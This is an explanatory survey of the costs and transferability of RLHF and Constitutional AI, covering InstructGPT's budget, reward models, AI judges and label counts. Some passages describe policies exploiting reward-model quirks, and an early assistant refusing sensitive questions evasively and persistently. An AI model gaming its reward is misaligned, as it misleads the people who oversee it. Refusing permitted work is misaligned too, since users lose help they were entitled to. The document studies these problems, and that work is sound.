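# The costs of RLHF and Constitutional AI, and how well they transfer to other developers, languages and uses

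## What the two training methods do and what they cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. In Constitutional AI, a variant from the company Anthropic, a model makes some of the comparisons using a short list of written principles (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*).

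*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the ideas behind RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models that summarize text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it at OpenAI to all kinds of instructions, turning the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their procedure has several stages, each with its own cost. A prompt such as "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" can go through all of them.

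### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. The developer starts with a network of random weights and trains it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective counts every token equally, whatever the quality of the surrounding text. The resulting model has learned a good deal about wine and cotton, but it only continues text. Given the question about the shirt, it may produce an answer, or it may equally produce a second question, like the next post on a laundry forum.

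In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. For the shirt, a writer might advise blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water, working in detergent, and keeping the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different. After this stage, the model responds to the question with advice.

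But imitation is limited because someone must write every example, and the examples don't show which of two passable answers is better. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), supervised training can teach accuracy and safety only to the extent that the examples contain them.

### Preference comparisons and the reward model

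Next, the fine-tuned model writes more than one answer to the same prompt. Suppose answer A gives the advice about cold water and the dryer, while answer B recommends hot water and adds a paragraph on grape varieties, and a rater marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's label make one preference comparison. Raters can also rank a longer list, which is quicker because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs.

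People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a main reason why preference data work so well. The label only ranks the two answers, so the preferred one may still be wrong, just less so than the other. Raters also disagree with each other, more than a quarter of the time in the InstructGPT project.

The developer then trains a reward model on these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned language model: they removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of words, and had the network put out a single number instead. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. For one pair, the quantity to be minimized is

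loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where the two r's are the scores and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between the scores stands for the log odds that a rater will prefer the first answer. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.4 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The model therefore predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

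In the example the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, it would be 1.31, and the correction to the weights would be larger. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a score from another reward model.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

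In the last stage, the developer needs prompts but no new labels. The model in training, called the policy, writes a new answer to each prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the early pipelines) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, warnings about the dryer become more common and mentions of grape varieties disappear.

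The policy does not simply maximize the score, however. The objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the policy's answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the frozen copy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of how to test reward models, used a β of 0.05 in its main training runs. With that setting, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable than it was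 before training loses 0.35 points of reward, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. With a β of 1 it would lose 6.9 points, and few improvements would be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and is fitted to a limited set of answers. A policy trained hard to maximize its score will find answers that score well for bad reasons. If raters tended to like thorough advice, for instance, the policy might give forty steps for removing one wine stain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists real cases of repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a wildly wrong answer. Bai and colleagues found that models they trained for too long added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile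 prompts.

Researchers can measure the effect by scoring the policy's answers with both the reward model used in training and a separate reference model that plays no part in it. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy is exploiting quirks of its reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces such a measurement by Gao and colleagues.

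*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this problem to a shift in the data. The reward model was trained on answers from the fine-tuned model, but each update makes the policy write less like that model. According to the paper's analysis, this shift may cause standard RLHF to miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The penalty slows the shift but does not remove it. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, but they must then pay for labels again. The 2025 paper proposes a cheaper correction, which reweights the old comparisons to match the answers the current policy tends to write. In the paper's experiments, this correction reached a higher final reward with no new data.

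For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Most other requests, such as one for advice about a shirt, have no such check, so developers still use a learned reward model for them.

In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests according to written principles. A model then replaces human raters in judging which of two answers is less harmful. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, so answers to the shirt question would still have gone to human raters. The reward model and the reinforcement learning worked as in RLHF.

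### Four kinds of cost

Outsiders hear most about the cost of human labels. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data company at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Large developers spend millions, some of it on data that is never used in a final model. Newcomers may also have to wait, because data companies give priority to customers with big budgets and famous names. The blog post *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that human data for post-training (everything after pretraining) costs more than the computing. It cites Bloomberg's report that Scale AI, a large data company, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Those figures cover sales to all of Scale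 AI's customers, so they don't show how much the data for any one model cost.

Text generation is a separate cost that is easy to overlook. A model must write the answers that raters compare, and during reinforcement learning it must write new ones for every update. Constitutional AI adds critiques, rewritten answers and a model's choice of the better answer in each pair. These choices replace human labels and reduce labelling costs, but Srivastava and Aggarwal note that the reinforcement learning pipeline remains as resource-intensive as before.

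That pipeline also takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues explain that PPO must hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward a half-written answer will earn. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, trains directly on the comparisons, without the reward and value models.

The remaining cost is staff time and the many trial runs needed to find a procedure that works. *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, in Manning's edition of Lambert's book, calls this the largest cost and says that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models. *The state of post training 2025*, from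 the newsletter Interconnects, also bases its estimates for Meta's Llama models mainly on headcount and data, with computing added on top. It puts the first LLaMA, from early 2023, at far below $1 million, but that model had only instruction tuning, and the newsletter says costs have grown rapidly since.

Repeated rounds of data collection make all of this harder for a beginner. Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The training code and evaluations must be ready when the first batch arrives, or the data become outdated. According to Lambert, a team without that preparation can reach the last weeks of its contract with no clear improvement and still have to keep buying comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. So a developer who replaces raters with an AI judge spends less on labels and deals less with vendors, but still needs people who can tell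 whether a run has worked.

### Transfer of the recipe and transfer of the behaviour

One way RLHF or Constitutional AI can transfer is for the same training procedure to work when another developer runs it on another model. RLHF has transferred in this way among the richest companies. Wang and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as products of it. These examples are little evidence that it would work for a university group with a few graphics cards.

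Behaviour transfers when a model trained in one setting behaves as intended in a setting the training did not cover. In an early example, more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which GPT-3 usually did not. They tested this informally, by trying prompts and reading the results, and a model that only sometimes follows instructions in a language is a weak basis for a product.

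A training method can transfer to another developer even if the model's good behaviour does not transfer to new languages or uses, and the reverse is also possible. A small laboratory might repeat the whole procedure and obtain a model that gives sound advice about wine stains in English but poor advice in Swahili. Or a company's model might behave well in a language its raters never used, though nobody outside the company could afford to train another like it. A developer who cannot get the method to work may need a stronger starting model or more money. If the model behaves poorly in a new setting, the obvious thing to try is training data from that setting.

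### Reusing data and reward models

Developers can also share the comparisons or the finished reward model that the procedure produces. The prices above make reusing them attractive. Lambert observes that many new teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. These teams have few human comparisons to reuse anyway. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

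A reward model may score answers poorly when it is reused to train a different model. Its scores are most reliable on answers like those in the comparisons it was trained on, and models differ in how they write. The same problem can arise within a single training run, as the model's answers become less like those in the comparisons. Lambert therefore advises collecting preference data "on-policy", from the model in training or a close relative. Written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning don't have this restriction and are easier to reuse with other models.

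*RewardBench 2* used PPO to train one starting policy, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, against 17 different reward models. The policy began with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models from the same model line, trained on similar prompts, raised it to roughly 60, with little difference between those with middling and good benchmark scores. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse, even though it and Tülu 3 were developed from the same pretrained Llama model, and some of the highest scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all. Training a reward model on a different set of prompts also lowered the results.

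Borrowed reward models worked better for choosing among finished answers than for reinforcement learning. When the researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, with no further training, the benchmark scores tracked the results closely (a correlation of 0.87). For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to apply the recipe behind a good reward model to their own model, rather than reuse the finished reward model. This spares developers much of the trial and error, but they still have to pay for the training and any new comparisons it requires.

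## InstructGPT: data, labour and compute in an early RLHF pipeline

OpenAI published enough figures about InstructGPT for a rough budget. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. About 40 contractors supplied the human data.

### Contractors and prompts

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with an informal cutoff of an average grade of 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and tried to assemble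 a team that covered many of them.

The people who passed went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and took hard cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small to allow this close contact. The researchers rewrote the instructions as the project went on. When labelling training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

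| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | contractors 11,295; customers 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | contractors 6,623; customers 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers only | nothing |

Writing the demonstrations took less work than one would expect from their number. Half of the answers to contractor-written prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, and OpenAI often made several training examples out of one instruction by pairing it with different sample questions and answers. Most of the other prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website, so they cost almost nothing to collect. A developer without a product has no such supply of prompts. OpenAI also lacked one at first, because few users sent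 GPT-3 plain instructions, so it had to pay contractors to write them.

### From rankings to a reward model

For the reward model, a contractor saw between four and nine answers to one prompt, graded each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

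These comparisons overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, the best answer appears in eight comparisons and wins all of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one pile, the reward model met the same answer up to eight separate times in a single pass through the data. It overfitted, which means that it learned the particular answers too closely and predicted the labels on new ones less well. The researchers then treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example, with the loss averaged over the pairs:

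loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × sum over all pairs of log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

This stopped the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the reward model scored each of the nine answers once instead of scoring it again for every comparison.

Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers had in an earlier project on summaries (73%). OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money, so the data can seldom be used to identify which comparisons contractors would disagree on.

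### The compute share and what it omits

Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them, so the share was

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 0.018, or about 1.8%.

Every InstructGPT policy, including the largest, was trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which saved compute. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training, and reinforcement learning would have needed far more compute if both the reward model and the value model had been that size.

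The 1.8% covers two training runs and leaves out the reward model, the answers generated for ranking, the failed and exploratory runs, and all labour. Ouyang and colleagues write only that data collection and training compute, "including experimental runs", cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. They give no number, though they mention trying five learning rates for the largest fine-tuned model alone. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. But the 3,640 for GPT-3 also covers one run, so the omission affects both sides of the ratio.

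*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by one of InstructGPT's developers, gives a "pretty rough" estimate that the whole project, including staff, contractors and computing, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That is roughly three to eleven times the share for compute alone. According to the essay, most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so a small developer would not save much by training a small model. The pipeline took about nine months the first time. OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months because it reused data and code that a newcomer would still have to collect and write.

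### Gains, losses and the alignment tax

Contractors compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good responses. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where answers had to rely on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on tests for social bias, and it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language.

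The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two free collections of academic language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models both did slightly worse than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 13,000 purchased demonstrations alone. Ouyang and colleagues note that the academic collections lean towards classification and short factual questions, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

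RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks GPT-3 had done well. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, a term that also covers the money and time spent making a model behave as intended. The scores below are out of 100 and are for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
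| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning and arithmetic about a passage) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

For the last column, the researchers added a term to the reinforcement learning objective that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Each update therefore trained the model both to give higher-scoring answers and to regain its old skill. This worked well on HellaSwag, where the model ended up above GPT-3, but poorly on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, the model recovered most of its loss on DROP and all of it on SQuADv2. Contractors liked the answers about as much with the extra training text as without it. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried a stronger penalty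 for drifting instead, but even a hundred times the usual β did not restore the benchmark scores, and it cut the reward sharply.

Preserving what GPT-3 could already do probably took most of the computing in the reinforcement learning stage. The policy generated 256,000 answers during that stage, and the researchers used eight passages of pretraining text for each one, or about two million in total. If every passage filled the model's context of roughly 2,000 tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token implies that training on them took about 50 of the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days.

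### Other raters, code and other languages

To test whether the results transferred to new people, OpenAI hired a second group of contractors who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. OpenAI also split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so neither accuracy could have been much higher.

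Both results concern people much like the original raters, since the second group came from the same two companies. In a survey that 19 contractors answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The tests show that the reward model had learned more than the habits of a few individuals, but not whether older people or people from other countries would like the same answers.

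The informal trials covered code as well as other languages. The researchers suspected that English actually made up 99% or more of the data, because their language classifier made mistakes. They printed a few prompts, picked to illustrate the behaviour. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. But InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and its explanation in the printed code example was not quite correct. The evidence was all qualitative, with no count of successes and failures, so it can't be compared with the measured tests across languages that other researchers ran later.

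### The share of compute since 2022

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, concluded that fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, it could teach the model little that was new.

The share was still tiny in some models almost three years later. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2%, which comes to $10,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour. However, the 5,000 hours appear to cover only V3's own training, and not that of the separate DeepSeek R1 models from which it learned some of its reasoning. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on the new kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning (quoted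 in the newsletter Signal to Noise).

That kind of training soon used far more compute. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, typical reasoning phases used 10^23 to 10^24 operations. That is roughly 20 to 180 times the total for InstructGPT's two runs, about 5.6 × 10^21, but far below the 10^26 of the biggest complete training runs. OpenAI's o3 had about the same pretraining loss as its earlier GPT-4o but a capability score of 149 against 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A gain of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training only brings out abilities the model already has.

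By 2026 the share of compute spent on post-training varied widely between developers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for the open model of that name, with several runs of each stage to find good settings, but pretraining still took most of the GPU hours. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports Cursor's figure that about 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. That share is high partly because Cursor started from another company's model, and not all of it is reinforcement learning.

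Little of this growth is likely to be RLHF in InstructGPT's sense. The published totals for reasoning and coding models don't separate training on human preferences from training with automatic checks. The 1.8% figure may therefore still be a fair guide to the preference stage of a large model, but it is a bad guide to post-training as a whole.

Research on how to divide compute between training stages has not found a single best split either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. With little compute, models did best when nearly all of it went to pretraining, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose as compute increased. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), that share rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always takes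 the largest share. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for developers with modest resources, as pretraining had by early 2023.

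## Anthropic's original Constitutional AI: which human labels it replaced

Anthropic trained its early assistants much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT, with people making all the comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-based task and picked the better of two answers at each turn, which gave about 118,000 comparisons. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and picked the worse of the two, which gave about 44,000. The labels were noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

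The resulting assistant was often evasive. It gave stock refusals to many sensitive questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded such answers for being harmless.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, dropped the human labels for harmlessness and kept those for helpfulness. The method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase.

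### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The supervised phase starts from a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. In Bai and colleagues' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack.

The researchers then add an instruction to the conversation, asking the model to identify how its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers next tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model strongly advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.

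The model can criticize and revise its answer repeatedly, because each revision has the same form as the original answer. Anthropic ran four rounds on every prompt. For each round, it randomly drew one of 16 principles, each with a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. Many of the principles cover harm in general and overlap heavily, while others cover one kind of harm, such as content unsuitable for young children.

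Next, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revisions from all four rounds. They left out the critiques, so the new model learned to give the revised sort of answer straight away. To keep it useful, they also included the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. A model wrote all of the training answers, which comprised about 731,000 revisions and 271,000 ordinary answers. For the same stage of InstructGPT, contractors wrote about 13,000 answers.

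### AI comparisons and reinforcement learning

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes a pair of answers to each red-team prompt. To the wifi question, answer A might refuse and suggest asking the neighbour for the password, while answer B might refuse and add a lecture on the user's morals. Another model judges the two answers, given the conversation and a principle drawn from a separate list of 16. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

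The researchers take the probabilities the judge gives to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to 1, so the judge does not have to write an explanation. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label becomes 75% for A and 25% for B.

The researchers trained a single reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on both these labels and the human comparisons for helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF, starting from the model that had written the paired answers, so at first the reward model was scoring the kind of answer it had been trained on.

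The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge reasons step by step before choosing. They used the helpful RLHF model as the judge for this version because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model.

### How many labels people still supplied

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | none |
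| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the finished models | 18,409 | none |

The human share of the comparisons behind the reward model was

135,296 / (135,296 + 182,831) = 0.425, or about 43%.

According to its abstract, the Constitutional AI paper makes it possible to control AI behaviour "with far fewer human labels" (Bai and colleagues). This is true for harmlessness, where the number of human training labels fell to zero. The saving across the whole pipeline depends on the comparison. If people had labelled all 318,127 pairs, AI labels would have saved 57% of the work, but Anthropic had never collected that many human labels. Ordinary RLHF with the same helpfulness data and the roughly 44,000 harmlessness labels from the earlier project would have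 needed about 179,000 human labels, and Constitutional AI saved about a quarter of these.

Even that saving was partly hypothetical, because Anthropic already had many of the labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that produced most of the human-written red-team prompts. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so the conversations supplied both prompts and harm labels. Bai and colleagues left the labels out to show that the method worked without them. A developer who pays for prompts in this way also gets human labels. The saving is clearer for the 140,335 model-generated prompts, because no person took part in those conversations.

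Anthropic claimed in an April 2023 policy memo that Constitutional AI does not require exposing crowdworkers to potentially offensive outputs. Crowdworkers no longer have to compare such outputs, but 324 of them had already tried to provoke models into producing them, to supply Anthropic with prompts. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Anthropic released 38,961 of the conversations, which other developers can now use for free. At the Mechanical Turk rate, the pay for those would have been about $58,000 to $74,000.

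Bai and colleagues state in their paper's discussion that they still relied on human labels for helpfulness, but later descriptions often give the impression that people had almost no part in the training. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Constitutional AI has no annotators, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) limits human feedback to the writing of the principles. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), which repeats the method on a small model, describes it as replacing thousands of labels with about ten principles. The original abstract can give the same impression, because it calls the list of principles the only human oversight.

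### The amount of generated text

The method replaced some human work with a large amount of text generation. For each red-team prompt, the helpful model wrote one initial answer, four critiques and four revisions:

182,831 × (1 + 4 + 4) = 1,645,479 texts.

The ordinary answers for fine-tuning and the paired answers for the judge bring the total to about 2.3 million before reinforcement learning starts. That last stage used about 1.28 million prompts, and people wrote only 14% of them.

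Some of this text probably added little, since Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made minor changes. In an example from the paper about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already advised against theft and pointed the user to food banks. The next critique described that answer as "perfect", but the pipeline produced three more revisions. The fourth critique was that talk of legal consequences might be too intense for young children.

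A reward model trained on human harmlessness labels gave higher scores after every round, but a reward model for helpfulness gave lower ones. The researchers warn that high scores are less reliable. Rounds two to four produced two thirds of the 1.6 million texts, so a developer on a small budget has good reason to test whether one round is enough.

### What the method presupposes

This procedure requires a model that already follows instructions well, so a developer starting with only a pretrained model could not follow it. Anthropic had trained such a model by RLHF with human helpfulness labels. It used those labels twice, first to train the model that wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, and again to train the final reward model. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could replace the labels, but did not try it.

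The model also needed worked examples in its prompt. Without them, it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or vice versa. The researchers supplied five examples of critique and revision, and six for the judge that reasoned step by step. One of the critiques, of advice on burning down a house, contains the mistaken statement that arson "should be condoned".

Anthropic still needed people to judge the results. Crowdworkers from Surge AI made 18,409 comparisons to rank 24 versions of the models. To study how many principles and revisions to use, Anthropic measured harmlessness with reward models trained entirely on human comparisons. Adding principles did not improve the harmlessness scores, though it made the revisions more varied. The training data for Constitutional AI therefore contained no human harm labels, but Anthropic used such labels to study the method.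 Another developer doing similar tests would have to buy labels, use an existing reward model or find another measure.

The judge must also be able to recognize harm, which depends heavily on its size.

### Larger models made better judges

Anthropic tested whether a model could pick the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that its researchers had judged. About half the pairs came from an older test on which models now scored well over 90%. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder, with subtler harms and cases where a helpful, harmless answer should beat an evasive one.

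Accuracy rose with model size. Step-by-step reasoning improved it, mostly in the larger models, and averaging five reasoning samples gave another small gain. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the judge was approaching the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Bai and colleagues expected even larger models to match it.

OpenAI later found a similar dependence on size. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, asked models of four sizes yes-or-no questions about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or criticizes the user. Average accuracy rose with size, from 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than chance, to 68%, 75% and 94%. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that generating data for post-training takes a model of GPT-4's class, and he considers GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 too unreliable.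 Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was an early exception, perhaps because it only had to choose between two answers. Lambert adds that leading models now judge so well that developers seldom need to train a special one.

Small models' revisions were less harmful when the models wrote a critique first than when they revised directly. Large models did about as well either way. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still better than the original answers. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Skipping them would have reduced the number of texts needed for the supervised phase by about 731,000 out of 1.9 million, or about 38%. Developers with small models need this reduction most, but their models' revisions would be more harmful without the critiques.

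### Results at 52 billion parameters

After the supervised phase alone, the model was less helpful than both of Anthropic's RLHF models. It was more harmless than the one trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then made it more harmless than either RLHF model, with little loss of helpfulness. The version whose judge reasoned step by step seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

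The biggest visible change was that the Constitutional AI model was less evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness replied that it was unable to respond. The Constitutional AI model recommended a career she was passionate about and named several fields. It also refused harmful requests, but explained why.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. For this evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who had earlier produced the human harmlessness labels had no such instruction, so the RLHF model had learned to give evasive answers, which the new evaluators marked down. This is probably why its harmlessness ranking fell late in training.

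A separate measure gave a different result. The researchers trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to answers to 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became steadily less harmful during training, as the Constitutional AI models did.

The RLHF and Constitutional AI runs also started from different models, the former from a pretrained model and the latter from the model fine-tuned on revisions. The AI judge had probably also supplied about four times as many harmlessness comparisons as people had. The results show that the method as a whole worked well, but not how good an AI label is compared with a human label on the same pair of answers.

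### Over-training and soft labels

Training for too long caused the stock comfort mentioned earlier and also made the model harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues describe several remedies, which they judged mostly by reading the outputs. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and drew from all 16 principles when labelling because a reward model trained with only one was less robust.

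They also changed how much confidence the labels expressed. A soft label such as 75% worked much better than a hard label that simply declared A the winner. The usual loss for a reward model shows why this matters. With a soft label q for answer A, it becomes

loss = −[ q · log sigmoid(d) + (1 − q) · log sigmoid(−d) ]

where d is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = q, which means d = log(q / (1 − q)). For a label of 75%, the best gap between the scores is 1.1. With a hard label, q is 1 and there is no best gap, so the reward model can always lower its loss by pushing the scores further apart.

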